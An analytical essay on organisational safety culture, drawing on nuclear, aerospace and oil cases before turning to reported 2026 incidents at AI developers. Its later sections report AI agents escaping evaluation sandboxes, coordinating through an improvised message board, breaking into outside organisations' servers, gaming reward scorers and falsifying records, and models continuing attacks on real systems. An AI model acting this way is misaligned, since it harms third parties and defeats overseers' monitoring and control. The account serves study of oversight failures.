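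| Authority to stop work | Staff stop and think when a problem arises, and safety can override production | A junior worker who halted a job and had the managers' support |
| Deference to expertise | People outside the chain of command review important practices | An emergency in which the person who knew most made the decision, whatever their rank |
| Attention to near misses | Staff report even errors that seem to have had no important consequences | A change in procedure after an event that harmed nobody |

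The advisory group wanted workers to be told to stop and think, and experts to be invited to review plants. Later writers also want junior workers to be able to halt a job and technicians to be able to overrule managers, which is harder to put into practice.

Reporting without blame also has limits. The advisory group wanted managers to discipline people for gross negligence or repeated failings, but not so harshly that staff would hide their errors. If an operator opens the wrong valve and says so within a minute, his colleagues can close it before anything happens. But he may keep quiet if the last person to admit a mistake lost a bonus.

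### Can good habits make a dangerous system safe?

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that had surprisingly few accidents for such dangerous work, including air traffic control centres and US Navy aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, jets land in quick succession on a moving deck, and much of the crew is young and inexperienced. The researchers credited constant training, backups for people as well as equipment, and flexible authority. Officers give the orders in routine work, but during busy periods decisions pass to whoever knows most, and even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck can stop a landing.

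In one well-known case, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Planes already in the air diverted to bases on land while the crew searched. The next day his superiors commended him at a ceremony on deck.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually fail, however good their safety culture is. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow thought the staff of a system with both properties face contradictory demands, because complexity requires people on the spot to improvise while tight coupling requires everyone to follow a central plan exactly. He put nuclear power in this category and recommended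 abandoning it.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the safety record of US nuclear weapons. He found many more close calls in the archives than the public had known about, although the record seemed to favour the Berkeley researchers because no American weapon had ever exploded by accident and no false alarm had started a war.

In one incident during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, shot at it and raised the alarm. Because of a wiring fault, the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

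Safety measures could also create new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near Thule in Greenland to watch the early-warning radar there, so that commanders could tell whether the radar had broken down or been destroyed in an attack. In January 1968 a B-52 on this duty, carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed on the ice a few miles from the base. If the plane had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, the United States would have lost the radar and the aircraft watching it at the same moment, as it would have in a Soviet attack.

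Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained these events better. He also found that the military often learned little from them, because secrecy and fear of blame kept people from reporting fully. Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, replied that his group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident.

The dispute is hard to settle because each side can explain almost any record. Perrow's supporters can say that a system without a disaster has been lucky so far, and their opponents can say that an organisation that had a disaster was not highly reliable. But Sagan's cases show that the two theories are partly compatible. The officer on the runway prevented a possible disaster, and the wiring fault that made his action necessary was the kind of surprise Perrow expected. A good culture can catch many such surprises, but probably not all, so it also helps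 to make the system simpler and slower.

### Challenger, Columbia and the normalisation of deviance

People can report every warning sign and still miss the danger. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in a booster rocket, letting hot gas burn through a joint.

Engineers had first found an O-ring damaged by hot gas in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttle had returned safely, a second ring backed up the first, and tests suggested that the ring could survive worse. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, therefore classed the damage as an acceptable risk. They accepted a wider range of damage as later flights came back with more.

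The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Each time a group accepts a departure from what it expected, it comes to expect that departure in future. No single step looks reckless, because people compare each flight with the previous one rather than with the original design.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. The worst seal leak so far had happened on the coldest launch, and the forecast for this one was much colder. NASA managers objected that a seal had also leaked on a warm day, so the data did not prove that cold was the cause. Thiokol's managers then met privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

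Vaughan argues that the managers mostly followed NASA's rules, which required numbers to support a warning, and that the engineers had a well-founded worry but poor numbers. Many people concluded instead that the managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers would not have been enough. NASA would have had to change what counted as a reason to stop.

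On 1 February 2003 NASA lost another shuttle, *Columbia*, and its crew of seven. A piece of foam insulation had broken off the fuel tank during the launch and made a hole in the left wing, and hot gas entered it when the shuttle returned to the atmosphere. Under the design rules, nothing was supposed to hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on most flights for which NASA had good pictures. Managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. When engineers tried to get satellite pictures of the wing during the flight, mission managers cancelled the request.

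The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. After *Challenger*, NASA had created a safety office at its headquarters, but the shuttle programme still paid for much of the safety work, which made it hard for safety staff to challenge the programme. Pressure to keep to the schedule had returned. Engineers again had to prove that a flight was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

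The board's findings support Vaughan's theory, but they aren't independent evidence for it because she helped write the report. They also suggest that reforms made after a disaster can fade in less than 17 years.

### What surveys of nuclear workers show

NASA had two disasters in 17 years, too few to test statistically whether safety culture prevents accidents. Researchers therefore compare many workplaces, usually through surveys of safety climate, which is how much employees think their organisation values safety at a given time.

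The best evidence from nuclear power comes from *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014). Two of the researchers worked for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, and the third worked for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In the summer of 2010, they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of those in operation, to complete a survey. Workers rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 to 7, and 2,876 gave usable answers.

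Morrow and colleagues compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The table gives the correlations for five of these measures. A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and −1 means one always falls in proportion as the other rises.

| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
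| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Harmful events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Injuries that kept staff from their normal work | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were statistically significant, all in the expected direction, but they were modest. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the overall score accounted for about 14% of the variation in unplanned shutdowns in 2010 and 7% in 2011. The estimates are also imprecise because the sample had only 63 sites, so the true value behind a correlation of −0.37 could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.13 and −0.57.

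The study also does not show that culture caused the results. Several shutdowns in the spring might have made a site's staff gloomier by the summer, when the survey took place. This objection applies less to the link with the following year's performance, but old equipment could make staff unhappy and cause frequent shutdowns in both years. The study supports the cautious conclusion that a low score is a reason to look more closely at a plant.

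The survey questions that asked people about themselves were the least useful. Almost everyone strongly agreed with statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and their answers had little connection with how the plants performed. Answers about whether colleagues promptly identified and reported problems were much more informative.

### Injuries and major accidents

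There are far more studies of other industries, mostly about injuries. Morrow and colleagues describe three meta-analyses in which the correlations between safety climate and accidents or injuries ranged from −0.22 to −0.39. Correlations were stronger in studies where employees reported how safely they behaved, perhaps partly because the same people rated both the safety climate and their own behavior.

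The meta-analyses differ on whether safety climate affects accidents or accidents affect the climate. Sharon Clarke (2006) found a stronger link in six studies that measured the climate before the accidents (0.35) than in 25 that asked about earlier accidents (0.22), as one would expect if a good climate prevents accidents. However, Beus and colleagues (2010) found that past injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Both effects may be real, since a colleague's injury could easily change how people answer a survey.

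Even proof that safety culture reduces injuries might be only weak evidence that it prevents disasters. NOPSEMA's *Human Factors* (2020), a paper from Australia's offshore safety regulator, points out that several sites, including BP's Texas City refinery, had very low injury rates before catastrophic accidents.

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A gauge gave a false reading and an alarm failed to sound. The liquid poured out of a vent, and the vapour exploded near trailers where contractors were working. Fifteen people died and about 180 were injured. Workers had let the liquid rise too high in most earlier start-ups of the same tower, so an unsafe practice had become normal there too.

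An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken its falling injury rate as a sign that its refineries were under control. But gloves, handrails and careful driving prevent most everyday injuries, while preventing an explosion depends on working alarms, sound pipes and enough experienced operators. A refinery's injury rate can therefore fall while its alarms, pipes and staffing get worse.

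Consultants hired by the manager of BP's Texas City refinery surveyed and interviewed its staff. In January 2005 they reported that many workers feared a catastrophe. Asking staff openly can therefore reveal a major danger before an accident, but in this case the explosion came only two months later.

Five years after Texas City, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, killed 11 people. Managers were visiting that day partly to praise the crew for seven years without a serious injury. According to the US National Academies, independent investigators found a deficient safety culture in both disasters.

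### The survey before the Snorre Alpha blowout

A survey can also give false reassurance. On 28 November 2004, a crew on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform in the North Sea, was pulling tubing out of a damaged well when the movement sucked gas up from below. The gas escaped through the seabed and made the water under the platform appear to boil. According to Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A*, 181 of the 216 people on board left by helicopter. The other 35 stayed and pumped heavy mud into the well until they regained control the next morning. Nobody was hurt, but a spark could have set the platform on fire.

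Researchers surveyed the safety culture on the Snorre A platform a year before the blowout. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared the results with two investigations of the blowout. According to NOPSEMA, the survey found that risk assessments were rigorous, people followed the rules and communication about safety was strong, but the investigators found poor risk assessments and broken rules. The owner's analysis, summarised in Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), added that the organisation had not sufficiently welcomed objections and critical questions.

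Several explanations are possible. The company, then called Statoil, had taken over the platform only in January 2003, so the culture could have changed after the survey. Investigators also look harder for faults when they know that an accident happened. And 21 of the 28 breaches they identified took place during planning on land, where workers on the platform might not have seen them.

How people judge a workplace also depends on where else they have worked. NOPSEMA gives the hypothetical example of a maintenance crew in which newcomers praise the company's safety system because it is the only one they have used, while colleagues who have worked elsewhere think it is poor. The crew's average score would be a poor measure of the system.

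Elapsed time is less of a problem in a Dutch case. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) reports a survey of a Dutch air force helicopter squadron, conducted only weeks before one of its helicopters hit a light post while taxiing. The 31 people who replied had described their squadron as open and good at balancing safety with the mission. According to the accident investigation, the co-pilot had seen the post and decided not to mention it to the rest of the crew.

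The title of the Dutch study overstates its findings, since one squadron and one accident cannot establish that good scores predict bad outcomes. Any organisation can have an accident, and the researchers had to use their own judgement to match findings in the accident report to survey questions. But in both cases the investigators found weaknesses in areas that staff had rated highly, so a good score alone should not reassure anyone. NOPSEMA recommends combining surveys with interviews, group discussions and workplace observation.

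### Is safety culture national?

Some investigators have gone further and blamed a whole country's culture. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who led the Japanese parliament's inquiry into the Fukushima accident, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" in his introduction to the English version of the inquiry's 2012 report. He traced the accident's fundamental causes to habits such as reflexive obedience and a reluctance to question authority. The Japanese version did not contain this passage.

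Gerald Curtis, an American expert on Japanese politics, objected that if culture is to blame, no individual is responsible. He argued that other people in the same posts could have made different decisions. The inquiry also offered a more specific explanation: the government, the regulators and the plant's owner had colluded, so nobody forced the owner to act on warnings about tsunamis.

The Onagawa nuclear plant is strong evidence against the view that Japanese culture explains the Fukushima Daiichi accident. Both plants had Japanese owners. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake's epicentre and also faced a very high tsunami, but its owner had built it on higher ground, and its reactors shut down safely. Americans also deferred to their superiors before the *Challenger* launch, though few people would describe the United States as an obedient country.

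National customs may still affect how easily an engineer contradicts a manager, and national laws affect what happens to her afterwards, but the laws are easier to identify and change. Without specific causes like these, "culture" can become a label for whatever went wrong. Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik (2015), in *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, warn that investigators who settle on culture as the explanation may stop looking for causes too early.

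### Building a safety culture on purpose

Governments have tried to require good safety cultures. Norway has required petroleum companies to promote one since 2001, under a rule quoted in *HSE and Culture*, a guide from its offshore regulator, Havtil. The Snorre Alpha blowout happened three years later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its first safety culture policy in 1989, but strengthened its inspections after workers at Davis-Besse found a corroded reactor lid in 2002 that everyone had previously missed, according to the NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*. An earlier review for the NRC found that it remained unclear what role regulators play in creating strong safety cultures.

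Changing the conditions of work may do more than telling people to care. Schein (2014), a specialist in organisational culture, describes a campaign to make doctors wash their hands more often. Rules and persuasion did not work well enough. When someone asked the doctors why they weren't washing their hands, they said it was inconvenient and took too long, so hospitals installed easy-to-use dispensers throughout their buildings.

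In April 1963 the US Navy submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people on board. Within months the Navy began the SUBSAFE programme, which requires documented proof that every part needed to keep the sea out meets its specification. Technical staff who don't answer to the people running the schedule can refuse to certify a submarine, and the Navy teaches its workers about the *Thresher* every year. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not fully SUBSAFE-certified.

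Better engineering and training probably explain part of this improvement. The Columbia board still cited the programme as a model for NASA, because its safety staff had real authority and did not have to persuade others before each voyage. The programme suggests that an organisation can deliberately build safe habits if it backs them with inspections and the power to refuse.

No study gives a reliable figure for how long it takes to improve a safety culture. In 2009 Norway's rail regulator gave the national rail administration a three-year safety authorisation on condition that it improved its safety culture. According to *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (2017), the administration hired an outside firm to assess the culture and repeat the assessment about 18 months later. That may be long enough for survey answers to change, but Snorre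 Alpha is a reason not to rely on surveys alone. The fall in automatic shutdowns at American reactors after Three Mile Island took about a decade, and better habits were only one likely cause. A literature review by PNNL, a US government laboratory, calls for more research into how organisations create and maintain their safety cultures.

Managers can rewrite procedures and bonus schemes within months, but earning staff's trust takes longer. Workers learn whether they are really allowed to stop a job by seeing what happens to the first person who does so when the delay is expensive. Such a case may not arise for several years, and punishing that person can undo what the new procedures achieved.

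## Safety culture in AI companies

Outside assessors could look for the same habits at an AI developer as at a nuclear plant, such as whether staff can report problems without blame and have the authority to stop work, but AI developers rarely let them in. However, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, both companies published detailed accounts of what had gone wrong.

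### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. In a test called ExploitGym, each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and were not supposed to reach the internet or each other. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards in its customers' versions to see the models' full abilities.

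Agents found previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, and used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

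The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as a search for solutions, but METR found that the agents were more interested in how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already knew how to produce the hidden data by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

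Some agents refused to take part. Many others noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined anyway.

### Three warnings before the attack

In late May, nearly two months before OpenAI stopped the agents, one of its teams first noticed an agent using an improvised message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call correctly traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test, which were using the message board and moving through the network. The staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

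On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the software service and shut it down. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, so they rebuilt it and removed the agents' credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had internet access again the next day.

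Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a day after another alarm.

OpenAI's staff and tools had therefore detected the danger each time, but the people who knew about the message board then did not get word to those who could have acted on it. The warning from Davis-Besse failed to reach Three Mile Island in much the same way, although that warning had to pass between companies. The decision of 27 June also resembles NASA's treatment of damaged seals, because the staff had explained the strange behaviour and then let it continue.

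Such warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI has not published how many similar alarms its staff handled that summer, so outsiders can't tell whether staff ignored a rare signal or missed one among hundreds. But agents leaving their sandbox during a hacking test is still a near miss, and OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

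### How independent was the investigation?

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redactions.

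METR's report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it barely covers OpenAI's culture. The account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI, so it is more believable where it embarrasses the company, as with the decision of 27 June, than where it reassures. For example, OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and the monitors may have benefited from what OpenAI learned in the meantime.

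METR has since called for companies to track such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It could do neither with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

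### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new rules mostly specify who must act on a warning. Before the incident, the company already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run it on the tests in question. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, uses tools during training or testing.

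The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the staff knew the alarm was real, so under this rule they should have stopped the test if the system had classed the alert as severe. The rule also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as the Columbia investigators wanted NASA to do.

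OpenAI also promised to decide in advance which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This matters because engineers are less likely to stop a run if they first have to find the right manager at night.

The rules were tested soon afterwards, on 20 September, when an agent in training again got past restrictions on its internet access. An automatic kill switch also failed that day. Authority to stop a model is of little use if the equipment doesn't work, so staff need regular drills as well as written permission.

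OpenAI found a deeper cause in how it trained its models. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model for completing tasks, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received full credit. This kind of cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model in the attack. Monitoring may catch this behaviour later, but the people who design the tasks have to stop rewarding it.

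### Anthropic's own breaches

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic began the review and stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. By the next day, it had identified all three incidents.

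The models had not escaped from anything. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued the attack.
- Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems.
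- An unreleased research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

In a letter to Anthropic published by his office, Rep. Casar complained that the earliest incident, from April, went undetected for about three months and that the company's own systems might never have caught it. Anthropic generally checked only a sample of transcripts after the tests. Detecting such rare breaches reliably requires monitoring every run, because only six of the 141,006 runs led to one. A random sample of 1%, for example, would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

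Anthropic invoked a "blameless postmortem culture" and approached the repairs as if it alone were responsible, although Irregular had run the environment. This is close to what nuclear advisers mean by reporting without blame. But Anthropic's first account also called the incidents more an operational failure than a failure of the models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) also identified two faults in the models: they reasoned towards convenient conclusions, and they took harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A later Anthropic assessment acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company's account became less flattering as it learned more, which is a better sign than if it had become more flattering.

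In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model began to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the tasks. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. No accident had yet forced Anthropic to take these costly steps.

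Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in training. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It has also added software that can block an agent's escape attempts during a test, and asked outside testers to confirm before each test that the sandbox is closed and the task is solvable.

Anthropic's August risk report revealed another gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the filters that should stop models from helping to build biological weapons had not covered contractors' conversations for eleven months. A gap that long suggests that nobody was regularly checking where the filters ran.

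### Who has stopped work, and when

The clearest evidence of a safety culture is a company's decision to stop work despite the expense. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. After the events of 20 September it paused training and other work with tools on its most capable models. Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

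Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks. Anthropic says it paused only the higher-risk training environments, while Nolan (2026) describes a broader pause in training unreleased models.

The shelved release is the strongest of these examples because OpenAI acted on a test result before customers had the model. The August pauses came after break-ins that were already public, when continuing would have been hard to defend. State attorneys general were also asking OpenAI to preserve documents, and Alabama's had subpoenaed it. The companies made all these decisions themselves, and the public record doesn't show whether a junior researcher could have forced any of them.

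In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

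This argument has some merit, but dropping the promise removed Anthropic's commitment to stop in a close race, when managers are most tempted to continue. The old promise also gave engineers who wanted to stop a rule to point to, whereas now they have to win an argument about what competitors are doing. However, Anthropic paused part of its training six months after dropping the promise, so the text of a policy is a poor guide to how a company will behave.

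### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He denied leaking the company's intellectual property, and the researchers wrote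 in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. In its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also promised to go ahead with plans to place outside assessors inside the company.

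Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right without seeing the evidence. A developer has good reasons to control information about its models, since a leak could help a thief or a foreign state. Working on safety doesn't excuse a serious breach. But OpenAI has not publicly said what the three disclosed, so their former colleagues can't easily tell which conversations with outsiders are safe.

That uncertainty can damage the culture even if OpenAI is right. A researcher who finds a fault may decide not to mention it to METR, because OpenAI dismissed the last person whose job was to talk to METR. OpenAI could reduce this fear without publishing secrets if it let an independent person review the evidence and report whether the dismissals were justified. It could also give staff a written list of what they may share with approved assessors.

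David Robinson, a leading member of OpenAI's safety systems team, had resigned in late September, shortly before the dismissals. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. One resignation and three disputed dismissals don't establish how most of the staff feel. An anonymous survey by an outside body, with questions about what happens to colleagues who report problems, would be better evidence.

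### Comparing the other developers

The best-known outside comparison is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers.

| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | C+ |
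| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a developer with good safety habits and few publications would get a low grade. They also predate the incidents of 2026. The two companies with the best grades are now the best known for having agents that broke into other organisations. This is only weak evidence that the Index measures the wrong things, because both companies searched their records and published what they found, while a developer that did not search would have nothing to report.

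Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Less is public about the other companies, and most of it concerns late safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, a few weeks before it published a safety report on the model, and xAI did the same with Grok 4 that summer. These delays show that the companies put launching a model ahead of publishing its safety report, but not whether engineers could have stopped the launch.

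Outsiders know even less about Chinese developers, and the low grades for Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba partly reflect this. These companies must register their public chatbots with the Chinese government, which therefore has information that the Index's experts don't. But registration concerns the chatbots' public output, and reveals little about whether an engineer can halt a training run.

### Laws that support a safety culture

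A law can't make managers welcome bad news, but it can punish them for hiding it and protect the employee who brings it.

| Law | Reporting incidents | Protecting staff | Outside audits | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Bans retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel | Not compulsory | 1 January 2026 |
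| New York, RAISE Act | Within 72 hours | No protection of its own | Not compulsory | 1 January 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | Without undue delay, for models that pose a systemic risk | The EU's general whistleblower law covers breaches of the act from 2 August 2026 | Not compulsory, though a voluntary code calls for outside evaluation in many cases | Duties since 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

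California's reporting deadlines matter less than its definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack caused none of these. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents did falsify parts of their records, but METR found that they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not people. Lawyers could therefore argue about whether OpenAI had to report the best-documented escape of AI agents so far.

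California's protection for employees has a similar gap. It covers safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to act, but doesn't give the same protection to staff who talk to a private evaluator such as METR. Even if the three researchers' account is accurate, the law might not cover their dealings with METR. Lawmakers could fix this by naming approved evaluators that staff may speak to and setting rules for handling secrets.

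The lack of audits also matters, because California relies largely on a developer's own account of whether it followed its safety policy. An auditor could ask to see the alarms from the past three months and how staff responded to each one. That would have exposed the decision of 27 June without the auditor having to judge how dangerous the model was.

### Can a safety culture survive competition?

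Some critics argue that competition will destroy any safety culture an AI company builds. They reason that safety work slows a company down, and that slower companies lose customers, investors and staff. They therefore expect managers to cut the safety work, with nothing outside the company to stop them.

Safety work takes time, as OpenAI's delays show, but some of it also saves time. The agents that broke out of their sandboxes also shut down a service that OpenAI's researchers needed, and training tasks that reward cheating produce models that are worse at real work.

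A developer can probably lose a few weeks without serious harm, especially when its closest rival has paused too. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer and still began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. Losing a year would be much harder, and no leading developer has tried it. Carelessness can also set a company back. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI faced investigations and months of repairs.

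The evidence on whether managers choose safety under competitive pressure is mixed. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise best supports the critics, because the company explicitly cited its competitors. Its work in April and OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model suggest that managers sometimes do choose safety, though most of the known examples were brief and several followed a public embarrassment.

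Outside pressure can stop companies from sacrificing safety to compete, so the critics' claim that nothing outside the company will do so is their weakest as a general rule. Airlines compete fiercely on price and still have very few fatal crashes, partly because the Federal Aviation Administration sets rules that all of them must follow. AI developers face much weaker outside pressure today, but governments can change that. The critics are therefore wrong that no safety culture can survive competition. They have a stronger case if they mean that, without outside support, a developer's culture is unlikely to sustain a pause long enough for rivals to overtake the company.

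## How the channels strengthen and weaken one another

One company's safety culture cannot stop a careless rival from causing a catastrophe. Industry forums and bilateral agreements can help by making the rival more careful too. The channels can also weaken one another, for example when lawmakers decide they need not act because a voluntary code already exists.

### A race between two developers

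Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled AI development as a race in which teams can gain speed by neglecting safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written at OpenAI, treat each company's safety work as a choice between cooperating with its rivals and taking advantage of them. The following example draws on both, with invented numbers:

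- Two developers race to build a powerful AI system, and each decides whether to be careful or careless.
- The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if the winner was careless and 5% if the winner was careful.
- If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A careless developer beats a careful one 90% of the time.
- If there is no catastrophe, winning is worth 100 to a developer and losing is worth 20. A catastrophe costs each developer L, whichever of them caused it.

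If only one developer is careful, its careless rival wins 90% of the time, so the risk is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 5%, or 18.5%. The careless developer's expected payoff is 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2L) + 0.1 × (0.95 × 20 − 0.05L), or 73.9 − 0.185L. The same method gives the other results.

| Choices | Risk of catastrophe | Expected result for each developer | Result if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5% | 57 − 0.05L | 52 |
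| One careful, one careless | 18.5% | Careful: 23.9 − 0.185L; careless: 73.9 − 0.185L | Careful: 5.4; careless: 55.4 |
| Both careless | 20% | 48 − 0.2L | 28 |

The first developer to become careful lowers the risk by only 1.5 percentage points. When the second also becomes careful, the risk falls by another 13.5 points. In this race, therefore, even an excellent safety culture at one company achieves little unless it spreads.

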